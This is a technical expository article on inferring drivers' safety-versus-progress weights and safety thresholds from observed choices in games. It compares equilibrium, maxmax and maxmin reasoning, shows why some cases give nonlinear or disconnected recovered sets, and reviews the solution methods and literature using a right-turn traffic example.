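With many players, even writing down the inequalities can be difficult. Suppose 30 drivers each choose between two roads, and a driver's utility depends on how many others take the same road. The inequality for one driver appears to involve every combination of the other 29 drivers' choices, of which there are more than 500 million.

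Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid this by grouping combinations that have the same effect on the player. Here only the number of other drivers on each road matters, and adding the drivers one at a time gives the probability of each number in a few hundred steps. They show that similar shortcuts exist for most standard families of games with compact formulas, including network games, scheduling games and games in which players share the cost of a facility. The resulting program is small enough to solve in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. It can also combine observations from several games, such as the same commuters on days when different roads are closed.

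### Predicting behaviour without settling on the weights

Waugh and colleagues designed their inverse correlated equilibrium method for cases where the goal is to predict what people will do next, and the weights matter only for that. The method looks for a prediction under which the players would have no more regret than in the observed behaviour, whatever their weights are.

Waugh and colleagues prove that a finite set of linear constraints is equivalent to this requirement, so it doesn't have to be checked separately for each of the infinitely many possible sets of weights. For each switch a player could make from one action to another, the method calculates the average effect on every measured quantity, such as travel time and fuel. Each list of effects for the predicted behaviour must be a weighted average of the lists for the observed behaviour.

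Usually, many predictions satisfy these constraints. Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the outcomes as evenly as the constraints allow. They show that this choice minimises the worst-case prediction error. The calculation also produces an estimate of the weights.

In a simulation with seven drivers who each had four routes, and so 16,384 possible outcomes, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Estimating each outcome's probability from its frequency worked better, but only after about 10,000 observations.

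The advantage of inferring utilities is clearest when the game changes. Waugh and colleagues added a highway, added a driver, made fuel more important to the drivers, and put roadworks on the main road. Their method's prediction error in the four new games was between 2.97 and 3.48, compared with 3.35 to 4.18 for a logistic model. Guessing uniformly would give an error of about 6.8, and predicting with the true probabilities would give about 2.7. However, the test favoured the method because the researchers generated the original behaviour from an approximate correlated equilibrium. It shows that the method works when its main assumption holds, but it did not measure how often that assumption holds for real commuters.

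Aguirre Salazar and colleagues object that the method requires only that the observed frequencies satisfy the equilibrium conditions on average, and does not model the distribution that produced them. For two-player games with two actions each, they instead look for the weights and the correlated equilibrium that together make the data most likely. This gives a proper statistical estimate, but the problem is no longer linear because the set of possible equilibria changes with the weights.

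### Choosing one weight from the recovered set

An analyst who needs a single weight has to choose one from the recovered set by some further criterion.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest two criteria. One is to minimise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to set many of them to zero and makes the result easier to interpret. This doesn't help in the right-turn game, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the sum of their absolute values is always 1. The other is to maximise the entropy of the weights, which with two objectives means choosing the safety weight closest to 0.5. Waugh and colleagues instead maximise the entropy of the predicted behaviour.

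In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) choose the point furthest from the edges of the recovered set. Each edge comes from an observation, so a small error in the data moves the edges slightly. This could easily leave a point near an edge outside the set, but a point deep inside would remain rationalisable. The idea comes from *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (2023), which applies it to single decision-makers. Choosing the circumcenter instead would minimise the largest possible error, but it is intractable to compute.

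Because doubling all the weights doesn't change any choices, Cui and colleagues measure distance by the angle between lists of weights, ignoring their overall size. To find the incenter, they look for the shortest list of weights that satisfies every inequality with a margin. The margin for each inequality is the length of its list of coefficients. After the driver waits for the accelerating car, the problem is to minimise *w*ₛ² + *w*ₚ², where *w*ₛ is the weight on safety and *w*ₚ the weight on progress, subject to:

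- 1.4*w*ₛ − 0.9*w*ₚ ≥ 1.66, because √(1.4² + 0.9²) is about 1.66
- *w*ₛ ≥ 1 and *w*ₚ ≥ 1, to keep away from negative weights.

The solution is *w*ₛ = 1.83 and *w*ₚ = 1. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a safety weight of about 0.65. Without the last two constraints, the incenter would have a safety weight of 2.8 and a progress weight of −1.8.

The different criteria give these safety weights in the earlier examples, where the driver first waits for an accelerating car and then turns at the second junction:

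| Criterion | After the wait (0.391 to 1) | After both choices (0.391 to 0.615) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the utility of the chosen outcomes | 1 | 0.391 |
| Maximise the entropy of the weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incenter | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The first row uses Sarkar and colleagues' objective, extended to two games by adding the utilities of the two chosen outcomes. Its values jump from one end of the range to the other, while the other two criteria give nearly the same values once the data set both an upper and a lower limit on the weight.

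Entropy and the incenter both depend on the units of the scores, though. If the analyst had doubled every safety score, maximum entropy would still give equal weights after the first wait, but these would correspond to a safety weight of 0.67 on the original scale. Rescaling a score also changes the angles that determine the incenter. If the scale of the safety scores is arbitrary, the analyst therefore can't use either criterion to learn how much a driver cares about safety.

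Cui and colleagues tested the incenter in simulated markets and on a simulated road network. In the markets, it recovered the parameters more accurately than choosing an arbitrary point that satisfied the constraints. A version that also used prior knowledge about the shape of the utilities did best. When three firms chose how much to produce, this version's average parameter error was 0.56, compared with 1.09 for the best alternative method. That is a large improvement, but 0.56 is still a substantial error on a scale where perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart.

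Feik and colleagues point out that a model can predict equilibria perfectly even if its parameters are wrong. An analyst who only wants predictions in similar games can tolerate this, but one who wants to know how much drivers value safety should report the whole recovered set of weights.

### When the constraints stop being linear

It would be wrong to conclude that equilibrium reasoning always leads to linear constraints. The utilities must be linear in the unknown parameters, though they don't have to be linear in anything else. A standard formula for travel time on a road, which Cui and colleagues use, is

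*θ*₀ + *θ*₁ (traffic ÷ capacity)^*γ*

If the analyst knows the capacity and the exponent *γ*, the formula is linear in *θ*₀ and *θ*₁, even though travel time rises nonlinearly with traffic. The constraints are no longer linear if *γ* is also unknown. They are also nonlinear if drivers judge an outcome by progress alone once it is safe enough, because the unknown threshold determines which score counts.

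Some nonlinear cases are still manageable. Goktas and colleagues show that if each player's regret is a convex function of the parameters, the set of parameters that fit is convex, so standard methods can find a point in it efficiently. Linear utilities are the simplest case that meets this condition.

The observer must also know what the other players did, or how likely they were to do it. Suppose a camera records that the turning driver waited but doesn't show the other car. If the other car speeds up with an unknown probability *q*, waiting is a best response when

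*q*(2.3*s* − 0.9) + 0.6(1 − *q*) ≥ 0

This condition multiplies two unknowns, *q* and *s*, so it isn't linear, and the set of solutions isn't even convex. It allows a driver with *s* = 0 who faces a 40% chance of the other car speeding up, and a driver with *s* = 0.391 who is certain that it will. But it rules out their average, with *s* = 0.196 and *q* = 0.7, because that driver would rather turn.

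Goktas and colleagues face a similar problem when they have only samples of behaviour and must infer the equilibrium along with the parameters. They say they can't ensure convexity in this case without overly restrictive assumptions. Their algorithm is guaranteed only to find a point that small adjustments can't improve, which may not be the best solution overall.

Even when the camera shows both cars, the equilibrium constraint assumes that the driver correctly anticipated what the other car did. If he waited because he expected the other car to slow down, but it sped up, the observer would wrongly conclude that his safety weight is at least 0.391.

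The observer may also not know the structure of the game, such as whose actions each player cares about in a network game. Every candidate network gives its own linear program, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With three candidates for each of 20 observed games, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding the structure and the utilities together is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

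Under maxmax and maxmin, the constraints are not linear even when the observer knows the structure of the game and sees every action, because the column that determines each action's value can change with the weights.

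## Why maxmax and maxmin give nonlinear constraints

A maxmax player judges each action by its best column, and a maxmin player judges it by its worst. Which column is best or worst can depend on the weights the observer is trying to infer.

In the right-turn game, turning is worth 1 − 1.9*s* if the other car speeds up and −0.5 + 0.7*s* if it slows down. A driver who cares mostly about progress would rather turn in front of an accelerating car, which has a progress score of 1. A driver who cares mostly about safety would rather turn in front of a slowing one. The two outcomes are equally good at *s* = 15/26, or about 0.577, and the best and worst cases swap places there:

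| | *s* below 0.577 | *s* above 0.577 |
|---|---|---|
| Best case of turning | 1 − 1.9*s* | −0.5 + 0.7*s* |
| Worst case of turning | −0.5 + 0.7*s* | 1 − 1.9*s* |
| Best case of waiting | 0.1 + 0.7*s* | 0.1 + 0.7*s* |
| Worst case of waiting | 0.1 + 0.4*s* | 0.1 + 0.4*s* |

The best case for waiting is that the other car slows down, and this is the same for every driver who cares about safety at all. Waiting is safer when the other car slows down, and its progress score is 0.1 in both columns.

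Each outcome's utility is still linear in *s*, which Feik and colleagues describe as a common assumption in work on inverse games. The nonlinearity comes entirely from the rule that picks one outcome per action.

### Working out the right-turn game

Suppose the driver waited. Under maxmax, the best case of waiting must be at least as good as the best case of turning:

max{0.1 + 0.4*s*, 0.1 + 0.7*s*} ≥ max{1 − 1.9*s*, −0.5 + 0.7*s*}

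Sarkar and colleagues give this inequality as their example of a condition that is "slightly more complicated (read nonlinear)" than the equilibrium one. It is easy to solve. The left side is always 0.1 + 0.7*s*. To be at least as large as the maximum of two numbers, it has to be at least as large as both of them:

- 0.1 + 0.7*s* ≥ 1 − 1.9*s*, which requires *s* ≥ 9/26, or about 0.346.
- 0.1 + 0.7*s* ≥ −0.5 + 0.7*s*, which is always true.

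The recovered set is therefore 0.346 to 1. If the driver turned instead, it is 0 to 0.346.

The cutoff is lower than the 0.391 that equilibrium gives when the other car speeds up, because a maxmax driver compares outcomes from different columns. He compares turning in front of an accelerating car with waiting for a slowing one, although the other car can't do both. Waiting for a slowing car is safer than waiting for an accelerating one, so a slightly less careful driver would also wait.

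Under maxmin, the worst case of waiting must be at least as good as the worst case of turning:

min{0.1 + 0.4*s*, 0.1 + 0.7*s*} ≥ min{1 − 1.9*s*, −0.5 + 0.7*s*}

A maxmin driver waits for every weight *s* from 0 to 1. Turning is very unsafe in one column and gets the driver nowhere in the other, so a driver who doesn't mind one of these problems minds the other. The worst-case value of turning is highest at *s* = 0.577, where it is −0.096, but waiting guarantees 0.331 at that weight. We therefore learn nothing about a maxmin driver's weight when he waits, and no weight can explain why he would turn.

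That result depends heavily on the odd progress score for turning in front of a slowing car. If the score were 0.5 instead of −0.5, turning would be worth 0.5 − 0.3*s* when the other car slows. A maxmin driver would then wait only if *s* were at least 0.391 and turn only if *s* were at most 0.391. The maxmax cutoff would rise from 0.346 to 0.4. An observer who uses either rule needs accurate scores for every column, including those for actions the other car didn't take, while an observer who uses equilibrium reasoning needs only the scores in the column that occurred.

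In return, the observer doesn't need to see the other car, because under maxmax and maxmin the constraints are the same whatever it did.

### The geometry

On a graph of utility against *s*, each outcome is a straight line. The best-case utility of turning is the higher of its two lines at each *s*, so it falls from 1 at *s* = 0 to −0.096 at *s* = 0.577, then rises to 0.2 at *s* = 1. This V shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph.

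The maximum of any set of linear functions is convex. At a weight halfway between two others, each column's utility is the average of its utilities at those two weights, and each of those is at most the best case at its weight. So the best case at the halfway weight is at most the average of the best cases at the other two. By the same argument with the inequalities reversed, the minimum of linear functions is concave, which is why the worst case of turning is an upside-down V.

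A maxmax constraint therefore holds at the weights where one convex function is at least as high as another, and a maxmin constraint holds where one concave function is at least as high as another. This set of weights can be simple if either function is a straight line. For example, the best case of waiting is a straight line, and the weights at which a convex function lies on or below a straight line always form a single interval. If both functions bend, they can cross several times.

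Mathematicians call functions made of flat pieces like these piecewise affine. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) gives two standard ways to write them, and both fit the chosen action's lead under maxmax. The first is a difference of two convex functions, here the chosen action's best case minus the best case among all the alternatives. The second is a maximum of minimums. Each outcome of the chosen action has a smallest lead over the outcomes of all the alternatives, and the action's lead is the largest of these smallest leads. The recovered set consists of the weights for which the action's lead is not negative.

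### The recovered sets written exactly

The maximum-of-minimums form directly gives an exact description. Let *w* be the list of weights, and let *w*·*u*(*a*, *b*) be the weighted sum of the player's scores when the player takes action *a* and the others take *b*. Suppose the player chose *a*°.

**Under maxmax,** *w* is rationalisable if there is some column *b* such that, for every alternative *a* and every column *b*′,

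*w*·*u*(*a*°, *b*) ≥ *w*·*u*(*a*, *b*′)

In words, some outcome of the chosen action is at least as good as every outcome of every alternative.

**Under maxmin,** *w* is rationalisable if, for every alternative *a*, there is some column *b*′ such that, for every column *b*,

*w*·*u*(*a*°, *b*) ≥ *w*·*u*(*a*, *b*′)

Here, each alternative has some outcome that no outcome of the chosen action falls below.

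Both cases use the same inequality, which is linear in *w*, and differ only in the order of "some" and "every". Once the observer fixes the column after "some", the remaining inequalities are all linear and define a polytope, a region with flat sides. With two objectives this is an interval of safety weights, and with three it is a polygon. Because any column may satisfy "some", the maxmax set is a union of polytopes, one for each column. The maxmin set is an intersection of such unions, one for each alternative. *Nonlocal error bounds for piecewise affine functions* (2022) takes the same approach to piecewise affine functions in general, using convex pieces to describe the set where such a function is at most zero.

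The separate cases come from the outcomes of the chosen action under maxmax, and from the outcomes of the rejected actions under maxmin. If no weight is negative, an observer can discard some cases before calculating anything. Under maxmax, the observer can ignore an outcome of the chosen action if another outcome of that action is at least as good on every objective. This leaves a single case when the driver waits in the right-turn game, so the constraints there are linear. Under maxmin, the observer can ignore an outcome of a rejected action if another outcome of that action is at least as bad on every objective. Neither outcome of turning meets this condition, so both cases remain. Turning in front of a slowing car is the worst case for weights up to 0.577, turning in front of an accelerating car is the worst case above that, and the union of the two cases covers the whole range.

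### Recovered sets with gaps

Intersecting convex sets always gives a convex set, but joining them often doesn't, as *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) points out for unions of polyhedra. The pieces may not even touch. Here is a game in which they don't:

| Action | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A | safety 1, progress 0 | safety 0, progress 1 |
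| B | safety 0.6, progress 0.6 | safety 0.6, progress 0.6 |

A is worth *s* in one column and 1 − *s* in the other, while B is always worth 0.6. A maxmax player chooses A if the larger of *s* and 1 − *s* is at least 0.6, which means *s* ≤ 0.4 or *s* ≥ 0.6. People who care mainly about one objective choose A because it might give them most of what they want, while people who care about both roughly equally choose B. An observer who sees someone choose A learns that this person cares mainly about one objective, but not which one.

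Maxmin can produce the same gap with the roles reversed. Let A score 0.4 on both objectives whatever happens, and let B score either 1 on safety and 0 on progress or the reverse. A maxmin player chooses A if 0.4 is at least as large as the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, which again means *s* ≤ 0.4 or *s* ≥ 0.6. People with lopsided priorities avoid B because it might give them little of what they want.

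More columns can create more gaps. Suppose there are three columns, with these scores for safety and progress respectively:

| Action | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.4 |

If a maxmax player chooses A, the recovered set consists of three intervals: 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.8 to 1. Each outcome of A produces one interval, and two of B's outcomes are slightly better in the gaps between them.

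Gaps make it harder to summarise what a choice reveals. In the first example, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 both explain the choice of A, but their average of 0.5 doesn't. Reporting only the lowest and highest rationalisable weights would give 0 and 1, the same limits we'd have without observing the choice. Choosing the rationalisable weight with the highest entropy doesn't give a unique answer, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally close to 0.5.

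Further observations can narrow the possible weights, as long as the person's weight stays the same. If the person who chose A also waits in the right-turn game, and used maxmax both times, the second choice rules out weights below 0.346. That leaves 0.346 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1. Seeing the person wait in a more tempting situation could eliminate the lower range. Until then, the observer has to keep both ranges, because discarding one could make a later choice look inexplicable.

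Economists face a similar problem when testing whether people's spending on one group of goods is separable from the rest of their spending. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes a two-step test that finds numbers satisfying one set of conditions, then checks whether the same numbers satisfy a second set. The test rejects separability too often because other numbers that satisfy the first set might also satisfy the second.

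### An error in the printed program

Sarkar and colleagues' worked example correctly takes the maximum of the weighted sums, but their general program, as printed, finds the best column separately for each objective and then adds up the results. These calculations differ because the column that is best for safety may not be best for progress.

For turning, the highest safety score is 0.2, when the other car slows down, and the highest progress score is 1, when it speeds up. The printed program combines them into a best case of 0.2*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 − 0.8*s*. No action by the other car could produce this outcome. Waiting would then require

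0.1 + 0.7*s* ≥ 1 − 0.8*s*

so *s* would have to be at least 0.6 instead of 0.346. At *s* = 0.5 the program would predict that the driver turns, even though waiting is better at that weight whatever the other car does. A maxmax player never chooses a strictly dominated action, so the printed version isn't maxmax.

If the weights are positive, choosing the best column separately for each objective gives linear constraints. Multiplying the safety scores by the safety weight doesn't change which column has the highest one, so the best column for each objective is known in advance. Sarkar and colleagues say that the search for the best column makes the problem nonlinear, but this is true only if the search applies to the weighted sum. They evidently meant the worked inequality.

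The printed program for maxmin has the same kind of error, since it combines the worst safety score with the worst progress score. In the right-turn game, this doesn't change the driver's choice, because it makes turning look even worse than it is and a maxmin driver waits anyway.

### Ways to find the weights

Sarkar and colleagues choose a single weight by maximising the chosen action's best-case utility for maxmax, or its worst-case utility for maxmin, subject to the constraints. For a driver who waits, the correct version of this program gives *s* = 1 under both rules, because the best-case and worst-case utilities of waiting both increase with *s*. The linear program for equilibrium also gives 1, so choosing a weight this way hides the differences between the three recovered sets.

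They solve the maxmax and maxmin programs with what they call a trust-region method, which limits each step to an area where its approximation of the problem should be reliable. They cite *An Interior-Point Algorithm for Large-Scale Nonlinear Optimization with Inexact Step Computations* (Curtis, Schenk and Wächter, 2009), which describes its algorithm as a line-search method and uses a trust region for one part of each step. The algorithm is designed for very large problems, such as those that come from approximating differential equations.

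The algorithm's guarantees are weak for this purpose. Curtis and colleagues assume that the functions are smooth, but best and worst cases have kinks where the best or worst column changes. Even for smooth functions, they prove only that the algorithm approaches either a point that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum or an "infeasible stationary point", where the constraints don't hold but no small change reduces the violation to first order.

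In the first game with a gap, the result of a search can depend on where it starts. A search that starts at *s* = 0.45 and moves to reduce the violation reaches the lower piece, then increases the best-case utility until *s* reaches 0. A search that starts at 0.55 ends at 1. At 0.5 the best case has a kink, so it has no slope. If the analyst smooths the kink symmetrically, the slope there is zero, and the search could stop and report that no weight fits, although 80% of the possible weights do.

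The opposite error is also possible. Sarkar and colleagues found a weight for every game in their traffic data, and they suggest one possible reason is that their approximate method finds solutions more easily than an exact one would.

Alternatively, the analyst can solve the problem exactly by enumerating cases. For maxmax, the analyst supposes that one column is the best case of the chosen action, solves the resulting linear program, and repeats this for every column. For maxmin, the analyst supposes a worst column for each rejected action and repeats this for every combination of columns. Together, the cases give the entire recovered set, and if none has a solution, no weight is rationalisable.

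These constraints are difficult to handle because there are so many cases. With five actions and four columns, maxmax has 4 cases and maxmin has 4⁴, or 256. If the same weights must fit ten such games, the numbers rise to about a million for maxmax and about 10²⁴ for maxmin. Extra players add more cases, because each combination of the other players' actions is a separate column. A driver who faces four others with two actions each has 16 columns.

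Most of these cases are empty, though, and with two objectives the analyst doesn't have to list them. The analyst can instead find the few intervals of *s* that each game gives and then see where the intervals from all the games overlap. For ten games of this size, that takes 40 small calculations under maxmax and 160 under maxmin. The final set has at most 31 pieces under maxmax and 121 under maxmin. With only safety and progress as objectives, an exact answer is therefore easy to compute, and there is little reason to use an approximate solver.

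With three objectives, the weights that make two outcomes of a game equally good lie on a line. These lines divide the triangle of possible weights into regions where the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The analyst can test one point in each region, then check the boundaries separately for weights that fit only because of a tie. Ten games with 20 outcomes each give up to 1,900 lines and about 1.8 million regions, which a computer can handle, but the number of regions grows rapidly with each added objective.

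For larger problems, the analyst can leave the search to a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For maxmax, give each column *b* a switch *z*_b that is either 0 or 1, and require exactly one switch to be on. Then, for every column *b*, every alternative *a* and every column *b*′, require

*w*·*u*(*a*°, *b*) ≥ *w*·*u*(*a*, *b*′) − 2(1 − *z*_b)

If the switch is on, this is the original inequality. If it is off, the inequality has no effect, because the scores lie between −1 and 1, so two utilities can't differ by more than 2. For maxmin, each rejected action needs its own switch for each of its columns. The ten games need 40 switches for maxmax and 160 for maxmin.

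A solver that runs to completion either finds weights that fit or proves that there are none, but it may take a very long time. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that mixed-integer programs are NP-hard in general, whereas linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. They also report that economists have used mixed-integer programs successfully on medium and large data sets, for conditions that would otherwise be nonlinear.

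Solvers save time by first letting the switches take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program. The closer this relaxed problem is to the original, the more cases the solver can rule out at once. The big-M technique, which switches off an inequality by subtracting a large number, is compact, but its relaxed problem is often a loose approximation of the original. *Balas formulation for the union of polytopes is optimal* (2017) notes that big-M needs only one extra variable for a union of two polytopes. However, the relaxed problem can allow points outside the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing both polytopes. Egon Balas's formulation avoids this by using more variables. The paper proves that keeping the number of inequalities small sometimes requires these extra variables.

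Other formulations use fewer switches. A traditional big-M model needs only about log₂ *d* of them for *d* alternatives, and *A mixed-integer branching approach for very small formulations of disjunctive constraints* (2017) uses only two control variables by changing how the solver divides up the cases. Huchette and Vielma (2018), in *A geometric way to build strong mixed-integer programming formulations*, show how to build small, tight models for certain unions. But no formulation can make the relaxed problem exclude a gap between the pieces. In the first example, the convex hull of the two pieces is the whole range from 0 to 1, so the solver still has to consider them separately.

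The methods compare as follows for *k* actions, *m* columns and *T* games:

| Method | What it guarantees | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-region search | At best a local solution, and only for smooth functions | Modest for each run, but may need many starting points |
| Enumeration of all cases | The whole recovered set | *mᵀ* linear programs for maxmax, *m*^((*k*−1)*T*) for maxmin |
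| Overlapping intervals (two objectives only) | The whole recovered set | *mT* small calculations for maxmax, (*k*−1)*mT* for maxmin |
| Mixed-integer program | Weights that fit, or proof that there are none | *mT* switches for maxmax, (*k*−1)*mT* for maxmin, with exponential time in the worst case |

Minimising and then maximising *s* with a mixed-integer program gives the two ends of the recovered set, but not any gaps between them. To find the gaps, the analyst has to exclude each piece of the set after finding it and run the program again.

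### When pessimism and optimism give linear constraints

Maxmax and maxmin reasoning give linear constraints when the observer knows the player's utilities and wants to infer how optimistic the player is, because the best and worst cases are then fixed. For example, if the driver with a safety weight of 0.2 follows Hurwicz's mixture of the two cases and waits, he puts a weight of at most about 0.59 on the best case.

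*A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) applies this idea more generally. It considers a decision-maker who ranks each option's possible results from best to worst and gives each position a weight. Maxmax puts all the weight on the best result, and maxmin on the worst. The method infers the position weights from past choices using linear conditions. If no weights explain every choice, it looks for those that come closest overall.

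The constraints can also be linear when the utilities are unknown, if the observer can identify the worst outcome without them. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) tests maxmin expected utility, a relative of maxmin, on people who buy assets that pay different amounts in different states of the world. In this theory, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them. A linear program can check whether a set of purchases is consistent with the theory. Because people prefer more money to less, when there are two possible states the observer can see from the purchases which is worse for the buyer, without knowing how much the buyer values each extra dollar. The observer can't identify a driver's worst case this way, because it depends on how the driver trades safety against progress.

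Even in markets, testing maxmin expected utility used to take a lot of computation. Demuynck and Staner (2020), in *An Efficient Revealed Preference Test for the Maxmin Expected Utility Model*, replaced earlier methods that searched a grid of possible probabilities. Demuynck and Staner (2024), in *A Revealed Preference Test for Choquet and Max-Min Expected Utility*, gave a test that is efficient with many observations as long as there aren't too many states. States play the same role in these tests as columns do in a game.

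In *PIE*, Chen, Hajiaghayi and colleagues describe a "payoff inference engine" that infers the payoffs of terrorist groups and governments from records of their actions. They doubt that such players reach an equilibrium, so they assume the players follow simpler heuristics. In one version, each player chooses the action that would have done best against the others' past behaviour, with recent events counting for more. The resulting constraints are linear in the entries of the payoff table, because the historical record determines which entries matter and by how much.

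In another version, a player's payoff from an action can be any function of the recent history, and the player chooses the action with the highest payoff. The resulting constraints may be nonlinear, but unlike under maxmax, the nonlinearity comes from the shape of the payoff function. The observer knows which situation the player was responding to.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways to choose among the many payoffs that fit. For the linear constraints, they either averaged a random sample of solutions or allowed violations but minimized them. For the more general constraints, they used a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to separate the actions that players took from those they didn't. The support vector machine did best on simulated data. The median correlation between its payoffs and the true ones was 0.73 in games with three players and three actions each, and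 0.66 when players chose at random 30% of the time. But both the true payoff functions and the classifier were linear, so the results don't show how well the approach works for nonlinear payoffs.

Averaging solutions also wouldn't work for maxmax or maxmin. Chen and colleagues point out that the average satisfies their linear constraints because it is a convex combination of points that do. In the first game with a gap, a large random sample of rationalisable weights would average about 0.5, the weight that explains the choice worst.

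## Inferring a safety threshold instead of weights

A driver who weighs safety against progress will accept less safety if the gain in progress is large enough, unless progress has no weight at all. Another kind of driver wants to be safe enough and, beyond that point, cares only about getting on with the journey. Sarkar and colleagues describe this driver with a single number, the safety threshold *γ*, which lies between −1 and 1. The utility of an outcome is:

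- its safety score, if that score is at or below *γ*
- its progress score, if its safety score is above *γ*.

This is a form of satisficing, which means settling for something good enough instead of looking for the best. A driver with a higher threshold is more cautious. At *γ* = 1 no outcome is safe enough, so the driver considers only safety. At *γ* = −1 the driver judges every outcome by progress except those with the lowest possible safety score.

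In the right-turn game, each outcome switches from one score to the other at a different threshold:

| Turning driver's action | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 if *γ* < 0.5, otherwise 0.5 | 0.1 if *γ* < 0.8, otherwise 0.8 |
| Turn | 1 if *γ* < −0.9, otherwise −0.9 | −0.5 if *γ* < 0.2, otherwise 0.2 |

Threshold utilities stay constant and then jump as *s* changes, whereas weighted utilities change gradually. For example, turning in front of an accelerating car is worth either 1 or −0.9. Because of these jumps, there is no simple inequality to solve for *γ*, and a gradient-based search would find a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

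### Why drivers might have a threshold

The idea comes from traffic psychology. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the level of risk that people aim for. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) defines this target as the risk that people "accept, tolerate, prefer, desire or choose". The theory predicts that if a road becomes safer, drivers will take more risks until they are back at their target.

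But a target differs slightly from a threshold. *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour* (Lewis-Evans, 2012) distinguishes theories in which drivers constantly monitor a feeling, such as risk, from theories in which the feeling arises only when they cross some limit. In Summala's multiple comfort zone model, which is of the second kind, drivers keep certain safety margins, such as the time left before a collision, and usually feel no risk unless they breach one. They do just enough to meet their goals. Threshold utility fits this model better than it fits Wilde's.

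Lewis-Evans compared the two kinds of theory in a driving simulator. In one experiment, 40 people followed a car at 50 km/h, at set gaps of between 0.5 and 4 seconds. Their ratings of risk and difficulty were low or nil at the longer gaps and began to rise noticeably when the gap shortened to about 2 seconds. Lewis-Evans found a similar pattern for speed, but Fuller, McHugh and Pender had earlier found that ratings of risk rose steadily with speed. Some of the ratings in Lewis-Evans's experiments also rose slightly before the threshold, which he attributed to asking people about their feelings afterwards.

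These experiments support only half of the formula. If drivers feel no risk at a gap of 3 seconds, they may well not care whether the gap is 3 seconds or 4. But the formula also requires drivers to ignore progress completely below the threshold, and we can't test that with ratings of risk.

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) infers thresholds directly from behaviour. Each driver in the model has two thresholds, and changes plans when the perceived risk exceeds the upper one or stays below the lower one for long enough. The researchers fitted both thresholds separately for each of 18 drivers using a grid search. Collisions occurred in 29 of 990 simulated runs and 28 of 990 human runs. Traffic rules and customs also shift the thresholds in this model, because two drivers can perceive the same risk while only one is expected to give way. If real drivers are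 like this, a value of *γ* inferred from a driver who had to give way may not apply when the same driver has priority.

*Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) found that estimated thresholds can be unstable. One measure of the time to a collision gave a reasonable threshold of 1.46 seconds in the part of the data where drivers were probably paying more attention to the interaction, but not in the full data. One proposed explanation is that drivers balance several objectives when the situation is easy to understand, and stop using complex information when it isn't. In that case, a threshold model could fit a threshold to behaviour that depends on simpler cues.

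### One test per interval

Sarkar and colleagues find the recovered set with a short algorithm:

1. Cut the range from −1 to 1 at the safety scores in the table.
2. Pick any one value of *γ* from each interval and use it to calculate the utilities.
3. Keep the whole interval if the reasoning model would then select the observed action, and discard it otherwise.

The intervals that remain make up the recovered set.

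One test per interval is enough because *γ* affects the utilities only by determining which outcomes are safe enough. Within an interval, *γ* never crosses a safety score, so the utilities stay the same. For example, the right-turn game has no safety score between 0.2 and 0.5, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 give identical utility tables. A driver with either threshold therefore makes the same choice under any reasoning model that uses only the table.

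An outcome whose safety score equals *γ* is evaluated by that score. Each interval therefore includes its lower endpoint but not its upper one, except the last, which also includes 1.

Sarkar and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that every threshold it returns is rationalisable, and complete, meaning that it misses none. Both properties depend on making the right cuts, which differ by reasoning model. Under equilibrium, the driver compares actions only in the column that occurred, so the observer only has to cut at the safety scores in that column. Under maxmax and maxmin, any cell could be the best or worst case of its action, so the observer has to cut at every safety score in the table.

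Using the equilibrium cuts for a maxmax driver could give the wrong answer. If the other car speeds up, these cuts are at −0.9 and 0.5. A maxmax driver waits at *γ* = 0 but turns at *γ* = 0.3, although both values are in the same interval. The algorithm would keep or discard the whole interval depending on which value the observer tested, and either result would be partly wrong.

### What waiting reveals about the threshold

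Suppose again that the driver waited and the other car sped up. Equilibrium needs three tests:

| *γ* | Waiting is worth | Turning is worth | Driver's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 up to −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | Turn |
| −0.9 up to 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Wait |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | Wait |

The recovered safety thresholds run from −0.9 to 1, which is 95% of the possible range. The wait rules out only a very reckless driver, one who would accept a safety score of −0.9. Under weighted aggregation, the same wait ruled out every safety weight below 0.391.

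For maxmax and maxmin, all four safety scores matter, so there are five intervals:

| *γ* | Best case: wait, turn | Maxmax choice | Worst case: wait, turn | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 up to −0.9 | 0.1, 1 | Turn | 0.1, −0.5 | Wait |
| −0.9 up to 0.2 | 0.1, −0.5 | Wait | 0.1, −0.9 | Wait |
| 0.2 up to 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2 | Turn | 0.1, −0.9 | Wait |
| 0.5 up to 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2 | Wait | 0.1, −0.9 | Wait |
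| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | Wait | 0.5, −0.9 | Wait |

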